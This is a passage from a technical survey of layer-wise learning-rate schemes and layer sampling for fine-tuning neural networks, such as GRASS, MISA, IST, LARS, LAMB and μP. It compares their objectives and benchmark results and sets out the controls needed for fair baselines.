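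When more than one layer trains, a layer's probability of being included differs from its softmax value. Drawing two layers in sequence without replacement at $\tau = 0.1$ gives inclusion probabilities of 0.07, 0.11, 0.71, 0.85, 0.19 and 0.07. GRASS doesn't divide each layer's update by its inclusion probability, so high-scoring layers get larger updates on average. The average effect is close to using learning-rate multipliers between 0.07 and 0.85.

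Tian and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the probabilities from the first 150 batches for the whole run. Comparing it with LISA and the full method helps separate the benefit of an initial score from the benefit of updating it. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six arithmetic benchmarks, with two layers training at a time.

| Model | LISA | GRASS, fixed scores | GRASS, updated scores | Full fine-tuning |
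|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 33.63 | 30.69 | 34.22 | 33.48 |
| Gemma-2B | 56.46 | 59.00 | 60.65 | 60.16 |
| Llama 2-7B | 56.57 | 56.59 | 59.59 | 60.46 |

Fixed scores did worse than LISA on TinyLlama, better on Gemma-2B and the same on Llama 2-7B. Measuring gradients once before training therefore gave no consistent advantage over equal probabilities. Updating the scores did better than keeping them fixed on all three models, by 1.7 to 3.5 points.

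One explanation is that layer importance changes during training, as Tian and colleagues argue. Another is that updating the probabilities spreads training more evenly across layers. If a layer's gradient shrinks as it trains, its score falls and other layers are sampled more often, whereas fixed probabilities keep selecting the same few layers most often. The size of the gain is uncertain. On Llama 2-7B, more than half of it came from AQuA, a multiple-choice test with five options. The fixed version scored 13.8% there, below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the answer format.

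The comparison with LISA is less direct, because several settings differ. LISA used a learning rate of 0.00005 and redrew its layers every 10 steps, while GRASS used 0.00003 and redrew every 25. LISA also trains the embeddings and head throughout, while GRASS, as described, freezes every layer it doesn't draw. The redraw interval alone could explain much of the gap. When GRASS redrew every 10 steps on Llama 2-7B, its average fell from 59.59% to 57.12%, only 0.55 points above LISA. The main results also favour GRASS because they use the interval and number of initial batches that scored highest on these same benchmarks. Running GRASS with equal probabilities and otherwise identical settings would show how much the scores help.

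Computing the scores adds about 2% to training time on Llama 2-7B. GRASS also moves Adam's averages to the computer's main memory when the GPU doesn't need them. Training four layers instead of two therefore adds only 0.14 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 1.63 for LISA.

### Sampling to reduce the loss faster

The variance argument makes probabilities proportional to gradient norms, so it doesn't explain GRASS's softmax. Liu and colleagues derive a similar softmax from a different objective. A small enough SGD step on layer $l$ alone lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|g_l\|_2^2$. To make the expected decrease as large as possible, one would always train the layer with the largest gradient. Liu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution $q$:

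$$\max_p \; \sum_l p_l \|g_l\|_2^2 - \tau\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_l = \frac{e^{\|g_l\|_2^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\|g_k\|_2^2/\tau}}$$

A large $\tau$ gives uniform sampling, and a small one gives a greedy choice. Both this objective and the variance argument favour layers with large gradients. Sampling by this objective is meant to make faster progress with each step, while sampling to reduce variance is meant to reproduce ordinary training with less noise. Only sampling to reduce variance requires dividing by the inclusion probability.

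MISA applies this rule to individual weight matrices instead of whole layers, using gradient norms adjusted for the size of each matrix. Liu and colleagues compared it with three simpler rules on Llama-3-8B, under the same limit on the number of trainable weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Sampling rule | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| MISA | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| Uniform | 71.1 | 85.9 |
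| Highest scores only | 71.2 | 86.0 |
| Lowest scores only | 69.6 | 82.1 |

Always choosing the matrices with the lowest scores gave the worst results, so the scores contain some information. But always choosing those with the highest scores was no better than ignoring the scores, perhaps because many matrices never trained. The gain from MISA's compromise is less certain than it looks in the table. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on the learning rate but only slightly on how far the sampling probabilities were from uniform. That is hard to reconcile with a 2.5-point advantage over uniform sampling, unless all the settings they tried were far from uniform.

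### Sampling adapters by their effect on the loss

Yao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-wise Importance Matters*, use a more nearly causal score. Their method, Importance-aware Sparse Tuning (IST), puts adapters on every layer but trains only a quarter of them at each step. Every ten steps, it draws three random sets, each with half the layers. For each set, it measures the loss with the output of the adapters outside the set scaled down to a quarter. Layers in a set gain importance if the loss is lower than for the other sets, and lose importance otherwise.

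IST also chooses which layers to train partly at random. For each layer, it draws a number between 0 and a limit that rises with the layer's importance, then trains the layers with the highest numbers. The table gives average accuracy on commonsense questions with LLaMA-7B.

| Adapters training at each step | Random choice (%) | IST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.1 | 73.7 |
| 8 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| All 32 | 74.7 | 74.7 |

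Choosing four layers at a time by score gained 6.6 points over choosing them at random. With eight layers, the gain was only 0.7 points, and random choice beat training the adapters in all 32 layers. Most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA in the eight-layer case therefore came from training fewer layers at a time. The 32-layer result comes from another paper, though, so differences in training setup could explain some of the gap. This score measures what the adapters contribute during training, which causal scores computed beforehand can't measure.

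Outlier-weighted sampling (OWS), first called OwLore, estimates a layer's importance from outliers in its weights, so scoring needs neither gradients nor task data. It combines sampling with low-rank compression of the gradients. When Tian and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B on commonsense questions, OWS averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for LISA, 75.5% for IST, 76.3% for GRASS and 77.8% for full fine-tuning. OWS's lead over LISA is small, and the gradient compression makes that lead harder to attribute to the importance scores.

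### Greedy and learned sampling in a vision model

*Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compares learned, uniform and greedy sampling. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, but it requires two backward passes per step. The paper's version, SL-SAM, reduces the computation by running both passes on a sample of layers.

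SL-SAM treats the choice of layers as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm must try each option often enough to learn which ones work best. Layers with large gradients become more likely to be trained again, and a minimum probability keeps any layer from dropping out. SL-SAM corrects for the sampling probabilities when it updates those probabilities, but not when AdamW updates the weights.

The comparison used DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on two sets of small photographs. SL-SAM reached 98.12% on CIFAR-10 and 87.83% on CIFAR-100. Uniform sampling was 0.19 and 1.64 points behind. Always choosing the layers with the largest gradients failed to converge, and 137 of the 200 "layers" never trained during the first epoch. (DeiT-Small has 12 transformer layers, so most of these 200 must be individual weight matrices and bias vectors.)

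Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the layers that were never trained. That can't be the whole explanation, because freezing most of a pretrained model often does little harm, and the greedy rule did as well as uniform sampling in MISA's test.

SL-SAM may also have outperformed uniform sampling because it trained more than twice as many weights, rather than because it selected more useful ones. It was set to train 20% of the 200 pieces at each step, but the selected pieces contained 47% of the weights, probably because larger matrices tend to have larger total gradients. Uniform sampling of the same number of pieces would train about 20% of the weights on average. Dividing each piece's gradient norm by the square root of its number of weights, as MISA does, would reduce this bias toward larger matrices.

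### Choosing the sample size and the interval

Training more layers at a time has a larger and more consistent effect than changing how often the layers are redrawn. Yang and colleagues tested both settings with RoBERTa-base on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Averaged over the redraw intervals, the score rose from 58.7 with one layer to 60.1 with two, 62.8 with four and 63.4 with six. Averaged over the numbers of layers, intervals of one to six epochs gave scores within 0.5 points of each other. With GRASS on Llama 2-7B, going from two layers to eight raised average accuracy from 59.6% to 62.3%, more than full fine-tuning achieved.

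The interval matters more when it is too long for the run. With two of 32 layers training at a time, a full cycle through the layers takes 160 steps if the method redraws every 10 steps, and 800 if it redraws every 50. A 1,000-step run would complete six cycles at the shorter interval. At the longer one, it would end partway through the second cycle, so some layers would get twice as much training as others. It is reasonable to train as many layers as fit in memory and choose an interval that allows several full cycles. Uniform sampling without replacement can then serve as a baseline for any score, as long as both methods train the same number of weights and each has a tuned learning rate.

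## Deriving layer-wise step sizes from an objective

Most of the mappings so far apply a function to a score, chosen because it seemed reasonable. A principled mapping instead derives the learning rates from a goal, such as lowering the loss as much as possible in one step, and assumptions that can be checked. The sampling probabilities were derived the same way, from the goal of an unbiased gradient with the least variance.

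### Lowering the loss as far as possible

Suppose the loss obeys a quadratic bound when only layer $l$ moves, by a step $\delta_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_l + \delta_l) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_l) + g_l^\top\delta_l + \frac{C_l}{2}\|\delta_l\|_2^2$$

Here $C_l$ is the layer's largest curvature. The right-hand side is lowest at $\delta_l = -g_l/C_l$, so the best learning rate is $\eta_l = 1/C_l$. The gradient norm affects the guaranteed gain, $\|g_l\|_2^2/(2C_l)$, but not the rate, because a plain SGD step is already proportional to the gradient.

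The largest curvature is a pessimistic choice if the gradient points in a flatter direction. Using the curvature along the gradient gives

$$\eta_l = \frac{\|g_l\|_2^2}{g_l^\top H_l\, g_l}$$

where $H_l$ now holds the second derivatives of the new-task loss. Software can compute $H_l g_l$ without building the whole matrix. If the denominator is negative, the formula has no valid answer, but Fisher information can replace $H_l$ and is never negative.

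The derivation of each layer's rate assumes that the other layers stay fixed. In the earlier example, the output is $a + b$, the target is 1 and both weights start at 0. If the loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$, each weight has a curvature of 1, so the formula gives each a rate of 1. Updating either weight alone reduces the loss to zero, but updating both gives an output of 2 and leaves the loss at its starting value of $\tfrac12$.

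*Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models* (Wolinski, 2023) includes these interactions. The method computes a small matrix with one row and column per group of weights, where entry $(k, l)$ is $g_k^\top H_{kl}\, g_l$, and uses it to solve for all the rates together. On two small image networks, LeNet and a version of VGG-11, ignoring the interactions made training worse. The computed rates differed between layers by orders of magnitude. Early layers had lower rates than later ones in LeNet but higher rates in VGG, so no single rule about depth fits both. Some runs became unstable because the computed steps were very large, and Wolinski presents the method as a proof of concept.

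A simpler but more cautious correction is to divide every layer's step by the number of layers, which is enough to prevent overshooting when the loss is a convex quadratic. In the example, both rates become 0.5 and the output is exactly 1. The division leaves the ratios between layers unchanged, so the formula can still supply multipliers for a base rate tuned as usual.

### Curvature-based rates in transformers

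In *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, Jinbo Wang, Mingze Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the average curvature per weight in different parts of GPT-2 and LLaMA models. Curvature was lowest in the embeddings, then rose through the query and key matrices, the MLPs, and the value and output matrices. It was by far the highest in the normalisation weights. This order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and then persisted.

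They kept the normalisation weights at the tuned base rate and raised the others, because sharp directions limit stability while flat ones allow steady progress. The multipliers were 10 for embeddings, 8 for query and key matrices, 6 for MLPs, and 4 for value and output matrices. With these multipliers, AdamW reached the same loss in nearly half as many steps in models of 120 million to 1.1 billion weights. The table gives the final loss of a model with 250 million weights.

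| Parts with a higher rate | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.834 |
| Embeddings | 2.818 |
| Embeddings and MLPs | 2.791 |
| Everything except normalisation | 2.784 |
| Normalisation only, doubled | 2.837 |

This is good evidence that curvature can indicate where higher rates are safe, but the multipliers don't come directly from the formula, because setting them to the inverse of the measured curvature worked less well than tuning them by hand. One reason may be that Adam already makes part of the correction. If squared gradients track curvature, as this way of estimating it assumes, dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_l}$ leaves only the square root of the curvature ratio to correct. Other multipliers also sped up training, so a single higher rate for everything except normalisation might achieve much of the gain.

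The result also gives little support for ranking layers by depth. When Jinbo Wang and colleagues compared whole layers instead of types of matrix, they found no clear trend in curvature. Reports differ on how much separate rates help. Vysyaraju and colleagues cite one in which they cut training time by 27% in a model with 1.3 billion weights. In another, a search over four groups of modules lowered the loss by at most 0.01, and the report recommended a single rate.

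### Limiting each layer's relative change

Another goal is to stop any layer from changing too much in one step. Suppose layer $l$ may move by at most a fraction $\rho$ of its weight norm. To first order, the loss changes by $g_l^\top\delta_l$, which is lowest when the step points directly against the gradient and uses the whole allowance:

$$\delta_l = -\rho\,\|\theta_l\|_2\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|_2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta_l = \rho\,\frac{\|\theta_l\|_2}{\|g_l\|_2}$$

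*Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) introduced LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling) to train image networks on very large batches. Larger batches mean fewer steps, which require higher learning rates. In a version of AlexNet, an early image network, the ratio of weight norm to gradient norm after one step was 5.76 in the first layer and 1,345 in a later one. A plain SGD step at a learning rate of 0.3 would therefore change the first layer's weights by 5.2% and the later layer's by 0.02%.

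With batches of 8,192 images, this network reached 58.0% accuracy using ordinary SGD and 60.1% using LARS, close to the 60.2% it reached with batches of 512. But unlike the SGD run, the LARS run had a five-epoch warm-up, so LARS may not account for the whole gain.

You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, report that LARS performs poorly on BERT. Their optimiser, LAMB, applies the same idea to Adam's update $z_l = \hat u_l/(\sqrt{\hat v_l}+\epsilon)$:

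$$\eta_l = \eta\,\frac{\phi(\|\theta_l\|_2)}{\|z_l + \lambda\theta_l\|_2}$$

The function $\phi$ keeps the weight norm within set limits, and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient. When gradients are consistent, the entries of $z_l$ are close to 1 in size, so its norm is close to $\sqrt{d_l}$. LAMB's learning rate is then roughly proportional to the typical size of a weight in the layer and does not depend on the gradient norm. LAMB made it possible to train BERT on batches of over 32,000 examples spread across many more chips, which cut training from three days to 76 minutes.

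You, Li and colleagues also interpret the ratio $\|\theta_l\|_2/\|g_l\|_2$ as an estimate of inverse curvature. The estimate is exact for a single weight with a quadratic loss that is minimized when the weight is zero, since the gradient is then the curvature times the weight. Assuming a minimum at zero is poor for fine-tuning, because a pretrained layer may have a small gradient when its weights are already nearly right, even if the loss has high curvature. The ratio then overestimates the safe step.

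The practical case for these ratios is also weaker than it first looked. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) reports that Adam and a standard form of momentum matched or beat LARS and LAMB at large batch sizes. *Improving Layer-wise Adaptive Rate Methods using Trust Ratio Clipping* (2020) reports that extreme ratios can harm training. *Revisiting LARS for Large Batch Training Generalization of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that LARS may converge slowly or diverge without warm-up. In Yao and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, LARS scored 0.7 points below AdamW on two tasks and 2.4 points below on the third, but all the SGD-type methods shared one base learning rate, which may not have suited LARS.

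LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so $\phi$ needs a lower limit above zero. Otherwise the ratio is zero and $B$ never changes. A zero gradient makes the denominator zero, so *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) adds a small constant to it.

### LARS and Auto-RGN use opposite ratios

LARS multiplies each layer's learning rate by the ratio of its weight norm to its gradient norm, while Auto-RGN uses the inverse ratio. Suppose the gradient norm is 10% of the weight norm in layer P and 1% in layer Q. The table is for plain SGD, with the higher rate in each scheme set to 1.

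| Scheme | Rate in P | Rate in Q | P's relative change divided by Q's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| LARS | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Auto-RGN | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |

LARS removes the difference between the layers, while Auto-RGN squares it. LARS suits training from scratch on large batches, where every layer needs to learn and the main danger is instability from one layer taking too large a step. Auto-RGN suits adapting a pretrained network to a small dataset, where the network may need to change in only one place and a large relative gradient can indicate where. It concentrates the change in the layer it selects but doesn't limit the step there, so it relies on a base rate that is already safe for that layer.

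### μP and the modular norm

LARS treats a matrix as a long list of numbers, which can be a poor guide to how much an update changes the layer's output. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) argue for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For one example with layer input $x$ and output $y = Wx$, the gradient is a product of two vectors:

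$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = (\nabla_y \mathcal{L})\, x^\top$$

The update therefore has its largest effect on the input that produced it, and its spectral norm measures the resulting change in the output. LARS's norm equals the spectral norm for such an update, but is about 32 times as large as the spectral norm for a random 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. An update that is 0.1% of the weights in LARS's norm can therefore be about 3% in the spectral norm.

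Yang, Simon and Bernstein show that keeping the spectral norms of weights and updates proportional to $\sqrt{\text{output width}/\text{input width}}$ is equivalent to μP (maximal update parametrisation). μP is designed to make hidden states change by a similar amount at any network width, so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also works on a wide one. It describes how rates should scale with width and gives every repeated layer of the same shape the same rate, so it can't rank the layers of a transformer. Vysyaraju and colleagues cite work that attributes most of μP's advantage to the learning rate of the embeddings.

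The modular norm extends this approach to depth. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, measure an update to the whole network by its largest scaled layer norm:

$$\|\delta\| = \max_l\; s_l\,\|\delta_l\|_l$$

Here $s_l$ is a scaling constant, not an importance score, and $\|\cdot\|_l$ is a norm suited to the layer. For networks built from well-behaved parts, the gradient provably can't change too quickly in this norm, which gives a quadratic bound that holds when all layers change at once. The optimiser then gives each layer an update of length $1/s_l$. The constant depends on how much later layers amplify a change and on a "mass" that the user chooses. Doubling a layer's mass doubles its update relative to the others.

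A task score could set these masses, which would keep the choice of where to learn separate from the conditions for stability. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (Filatov et al., 2025) found that the best learning rate and batch size reached the same norm for different lengths of training. That supports controlling norms but doesn't determine how to divide the learning between layers.

### Trading new learning against old abilities

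The third goal is to learn the new task while limiting harm to old abilities. Let $F_l$ be the curvature of the old loss, estimated by Fisher information, and let $\lambda$ now set how much old abilities matter. If the old loss starts at a minimum, a plain SGD step in layer $l$ changes the combined objective by about

$$-\eta_l\|g_l\|_2^2 + \tfrac12\eta_l^2\, g_l^\top H_l\, g_l + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\eta_l^2\, g_l^\top F_l\, g_l$$

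Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta_l$ to zero gives

$$\eta_l = \frac{\|g_l\|_2^2}{g_l^\top (H_l + \lambda F_l)\, g_l}$$

Take two layers with $\|g_l\|_2^2 = 4$ and $g_l^\top H_l\, g_l = 8$, and set $\lambda = 1$. The old curvature along the gradient, $g_l^\top F_l\, g_l$, is 0 in the first layer and 32 in the second, so their learning rates are $4/8 = 0.5$ and $4/40 = 0.1$.

| | First layer | Second layer | Second layer at the first layer's rate |
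|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the new loss | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Rise in the old loss | 0 | 0.16 | 4 |

The lower rate in the second layer keeps 36% of the gain but only 4% of the harm. Both layers have the same gradient norm, so a task score based on that norm would have been the same for both.

With the empirical Fisher, the old-task term is an average over $N$ examples of the abilities to keep:

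$$g_l^\top F_l\, g_l = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big(g_l^\top \nabla_{\theta_l} \log p(y_i|x_i)\big)^2$$

This quantity measures how much the new-task gradient overlaps with the gradients of the old examples. A layer can have a high Fisher score and still be safe to train if the new task moves it in an unrelated direction. The per-weight Fisher score in the earlier two-score procedure ignores direction, so the overlap is a better retention score when a single new task is known in advance.

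Under Adam, the step follows $z_l$ instead of the gradient, and the best rate is $g_l^\top z_l / \big(z_l^\top(H_l+\lambda F_l)z_l\big)$. Suppose every entry of $z_l$ is 1 or −1, with the same sign as the gradient, and the curvatures are $\bar H_l$ and $\bar F_l$ in every direction. The formula then becomes

$$\eta_l = \frac{\text{mean absolute gradient in layer } l}{\bar H_l + \lambda \bar F_l}$$

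This partly justifies combining a gradient score with a Fisher score under AdamW. The task score belongs in the numerator because Adam, unlike plain SGD, takes steps of nearly the same size regardless of the gradient's size.

The formula limits the harm from each step but does not account for how far the weights have already moved. Like any lower learning rate, it therefore only delays the loss of the old ability. A longer run needs a penalty on that movement, such as elastic weight consolidation.

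### Where a causal score could enter

These formulas use gradients, curvatures and norms, but not the effect of restoring or removing an activation. In the earlier two-weight example, ablation gives all the importance to $a$, but both weights have the same curvature and only $b$ has a gradient, so the ablation score matches neither.

Causal tracing scores are only partly connected to weight gradients. The weight gradient and the effect of a very small change to a layer's output both depend on the gradient at that output. But causal tracing makes large changes, often on corrupted prompts, and its result doesn't depend on the direction in which fine-tuning will move the weights.

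A causal score measured on old abilities could replace the old-task term only under an extra assumption: $s_l$ must be proportional to $g_l^\top F_l\, g_l$, with the same constant $k$ in every layer. The rate would then be

$$\eta_l = \frac{\|g_l\|_2^2}{g_l^\top H_l\, g_l + \lambda k s_l}$$

One can test the assumption by computing both quantities. But a single backward pass per old example gives the overlap for every layer at once, usually with much less computation than causal tracing. If gradients are available, there is little reason to use causal tracing as a substitute.

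### Exact results for two steps

The derivations above mostly treat layers separately. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) analyses two layers that learn together. Its main model is a linear network, $f(x) = \tfrac1n x^\top W_1W_2$, trained to learn a linear function. $W_1$ and $W_2$ start as random orthogonal matrices of width $n$. The paper fixes the sum of the two learning rates, $S = \eta_1 + \eta_2$, and examines how to divide it between the layers.

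Their formulas are easier to read in terms of $S$ and the product $P = \eta_1\eta_2$. After one step of gradient descent, the test loss is

$$\left(\frac{S}{n^2} - 1\right)^2 + \frac1n + \frac{2P}{n^5} + \frac{P^2}{n^7}$$

and after two steps it is

$$\left(\frac{2S(P+n^3)}{n^5} - 1\right)^2 + \frac1n\left(1+\frac{P}{n^3}\right)^4 + \frac{16P^2}{n^7} + \frac{8P}{n^5}\left(1+\frac{P}{n^3}\right)^2$$

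These are leading-order results for wide networks. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when the rates are equal. The one-step loss rises with the product, so equal rates are the worst choice. After two steps, a larger product also makes the first term smaller, because each layer's second gradient passes through what the other layer has just learned. The table applies the formulas to a network of width 1,000 with $S = 2n^{1.5}$, about 63,000. (Rates this high are normal here because the network divides its output by $n$.)

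| Division of the learning rate | Test loss after one step | Test loss after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| All to one layer | 0.8785 | 0.764 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.8791 | 0.625 |
| Equal | 0.8795 | 0.590 |

After one step, unequal rates are only about 0.1% better. After two steps, equal rates give a loss 23% lower than training one layer alone. Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues prove that equal rates are a local minimum after two steps when the network is wide enough and each rate is $n^\alpha$ with $1 < \alpha \le 1.5$. A similar result holds for a three-layer network with a fixed output layer when $0 < \alpha \le 2/3$. In simulations, the pattern also appeared with Gaussian starting weights, noisy labels, up to eight linear layers, and a small nonlinear network.

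They explain the one-step result by the different roles of the two layers and suggest starting with unequal rates and balancing them later. The formulas don't establish either point. Swapping $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ leaves both losses unchanged, so the analysis can't show which layer should train faster. The two-step formula also uses the same rates in both steps, so it doesn't test moving from unequal to balanced rates.

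They also tried a schedule that gives the layer with the smaller weight norm the higher rate, which is the opposite of how LARS treats weight norms. It did better than a uniform rate in a network whose two layers started with norms of 1 and 6. The main limitation for fine-tuning is that all these networks start from random weights, so they have no existing abilities to preserve and no layer that already works well. The result therefore supports equal rates as a default but not as a rule for pretrained models.

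### Objectives and assumptions compared

| Mapping | Objective | Main assumptions | Known violations or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse curvature | Lower the new loss most in one step | Layers don't interact, and the quadratic estimate holds over the whole step | Layers interact strongly in small image networks; hand-tuned rates beat the plain inverse in transformers |
| LARS and LAMB | Lower the loss fastest for a fixed relative change | Weight norm sets the safe step size | Zero-initialised LoRA matrices; small gradients in pretrained layers |
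| μP | Keep changes in hidden states similar as width grows | Updates align with the layer's inputs | Gives no ranking of layers with the same shape |
| Modular norm | Keep learning balanced across width and depth | Every part of the network is well-behaved in its norm | The user must choose the masses |
| Gradient and Fisher trade-off | Balance new learning against harm to old abilities | The old loss starts at a minimum, and layers don't interact | Repeated steps can still erase the old ability |
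| Causal score in place of the old-task term | The same trade-off | The score is proportional to $g_l^\top F_l\, g_l$ | Fails in the two-weight example |
| Equal rates | Lowest test loss after two steps for a fixed sum of rates | A wide linear network with random starting weights | Pretrained layers differ in what they already do |

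## Testing a layer-wise scheme against fair controls

A scheme derived from a sensible objective still has to beat simpler ways of training. This comparison can mislead because multipliers usually change the average learning rate as well as its distribution across layers. The min-max multipliers in the six-layer example average 0.39. If a run with these multipliers beats a run with every layer at the base rate $\eta$, the gain may come from favoring the high-scoring layers, or $\eta$ may have been too high for all of them. A rate-matched control, which trains every layer at $0.39\eta$, helps separate the two explanations.

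Research on LoRA shows that comparing methods at an untuned learning rate can be misleading. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared plain LoRA with its variants at eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. But when each method used its best rate, plain LoRA did better than most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods and also found that plain LoRA often matched or beat the others once the learning rates were well chosen. A layer-wise scheme that shifts the average rate can gain a false advantage in the same way, although neither paper is about layer-wise rates.

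### The effective-rate study

Vysyaraju and colleagues measured this effect in image classifiers trained from scratch. They wrote 38 layer-wise strategies, most of which divide the network by depth into two to six groups and give each group a multiplier. No multiplier exceeded 1, so every strategy lowered the average learning rate to between 0.12 and 0.78 times the base rate.

They compared the strategies with uniform runs that used the same code and settings, in 738 one-epoch trials on 23 architectures, nearly all with CIFAR-10. The layer-wise strategy won only 136 trials, or 18.4%, though the share ranged from 0% to 89% across architectures.

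The average rate predicted much of this. In all 22 architectures with enough trials to check, strategies with a higher average rate tended to be more accurate. Cutting the average to a tenth of the base rate was associated with a loss of about 15 points. Within an architecture, the ordinary mean of the multipliers explained 36.4% of the variation between strategies, while the power mean with an exponent of 0.35, which gives slow groups more influence, explained 42.6%. The power mean was also better for choosing a strategy without any training. The strategy with the highest power mean fell 1.1 points short of the best one on average, compared with 3.7 points for the one with the highest ordinary mean.

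Thirteen strategies had a group with a multiplier of 0.01 or less. These did 2.8 points worse than the ordinary mean predicted and 1.2 points worse than the power mean predicted. The penalty didn't grow as multipliers fell to 0.00001, so a group at 0.01 may already be close to frozen. Vysyaraju and colleagues found this penalty in the same trials they used to estimate the exponent, so it needs an independent test.

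Lowering the base rate would hurt if it was already too low for most of these networks. To test this, they raised the base rate tenfold in six architectures and trained for ten epochs with five seeds. The table compares two kinds of run with a uniform run at the full base rate.

| Result | Base rate 0.01 | Base rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-matched control beat the uniform run | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
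| Average difference for the rate-matched control | −2.9 points | +1.8 points |
| ULMFiT's rule beat the uniform run | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The rate-matched control treats all layers alike, so the choice of layers can't explain its reversal. Lowering the higher base rate for every layer also helped in most architectures, so a gain from ULMFiT's rule at that base rate alone isn't enough to show that early layers need protection.

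### Tuned baselines and the ConvNeXt case

Comparing a scheme with a rate-matched control doesn't show whether the scheme is worth using, because the control's learning rate may be a poor choice. Vysyaraju and colleagues therefore also tuned uniform baselines for three architectures and trained for 100 epochs. The layer-wise strategy finished 0.19 points below the tuned baseline on GoogLeNet, 0.49 below on DenseNet and 2.37 below on ConvNeXt. They had decided in advance to treat differences within 1.53 points as negligible, so the GoogLeNet and DenseNet results count as ties.

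The results for ConvNeXt depended heavily on the baseline. With the original settings, the strategy beat the uniform run by 3.4 points after 100 epochs and the rate-matched control by 6.4. Lowering the average rate had therefore reduced accuracy by about 3 points, while distributing the reduction unevenly had raised it by 6.4. Yet the strategy still lost to a well-tuned uniform run, which used AdamW because SGD didn't reach the accuracy the researchers required of a tuned baseline. Uneven rates can thus offset some of the harm from poor settings even when they aren't the best way to train the network.

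The advantage over a rate-matched control also varied with the architecture and the length of training. At ten epochs, the layer-wise strategy beat the control in 10 of 12 comparisons across the six architectures and two base rates, by a median of 0.85 points. On GoogLeNet, it led by 0.7 points at ten epochs but trailed by 0.9 at 100.

Giving a strategy and its control the same ordinary mean learning rate may not match their overall rates exactly. Measured by the power mean, an uneven strategy trains more slowly than its control, so it could win simply because the base rate is too high. That can't explain the ConvNeXt result after 100 epochs, since a lower average rate made performance worse there.

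### What may carry over to fine-tuning

These networks had no pretrained features for slower training to protect. In fine-tuning, slower training can preserve old abilities, and freezing some layers often does little harm. There is therefore no strong reason to expect the 18.4% win rate, the exponent of 0.35 or the penalty for tiny multipliers to carry over to fine-tuning. The strategies also never raised a layer's rate above the base rate, whereas several published schemes do.

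The confound does carry over, because any set of multipliers has an average. The need to rerun baselines carries over too. Vysyaraju and colleagues first compared new strategies with accuracies stored in a model library, and those chosen for their apparent success seemed to gain 9.0 points. Compared with freshly trained baselines, the same strategies lost 3.9 points. L2-LoRA and IST both took a LoRA result from another paper, so part of their reported advantage could have a similar cause.

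### Testing every choice of layers

A freezing mask also needs a control that trains the same number of layers, chosen in another way. For a small network, it's possible to test every choice. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, did this with ResNet-18, an image classifier, after dividing its layers into seven groups. The diagnostic score was each group's gradient norm on images the network misclassified. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that this score shows which layers to repair.

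Pasichnyk retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three groups for 30 epochs. The table shows the number of errors fixed minus the number of new ones. Before retraining, there were 453 errors on 10,000 test images.

| Rank | Net gain | Groups retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +18 | layer3, bn1, conv1 |
| 2 | +15 | layer4, layer3, bn1 |
| 3 | +14 | layer2, bn1, conv1 |
| 11 | +7 | layer3, conv1, layer2 (highest scores) |
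| 34 | −14 | fc, layer4, bn1 |
| 35 | −20 | fc, layer4, layer1 |

The set with the highest scores came 11th out of 35, and a randomly chosen set would do at least as well 31% of the time. It beat the average set, which fixed about two errors. The test is demanding, since only first place would have been significant at the 5% level. But it also favoured the diagnostic, which used errors on the same test images used to measure the result. All the outcomes fell within a range of about 0.2 points of accuracy, so no choice of set could have gained much.

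The ranking was still somewhat informative. Sets that included layer3, the highest-scoring group, fixed 6.2 errors on average, while sets without it added 1.4. Pasichnyk also argues that low scores show which layers to avoid, because the worst sets consisted mostly of low-scoring groups. The evidence is mixed, since bn1 had the second-lowest score but appears in all three of the best sets. The sets also differ greatly in size, because layer4 alone holds about three-quarters of the network's weights.

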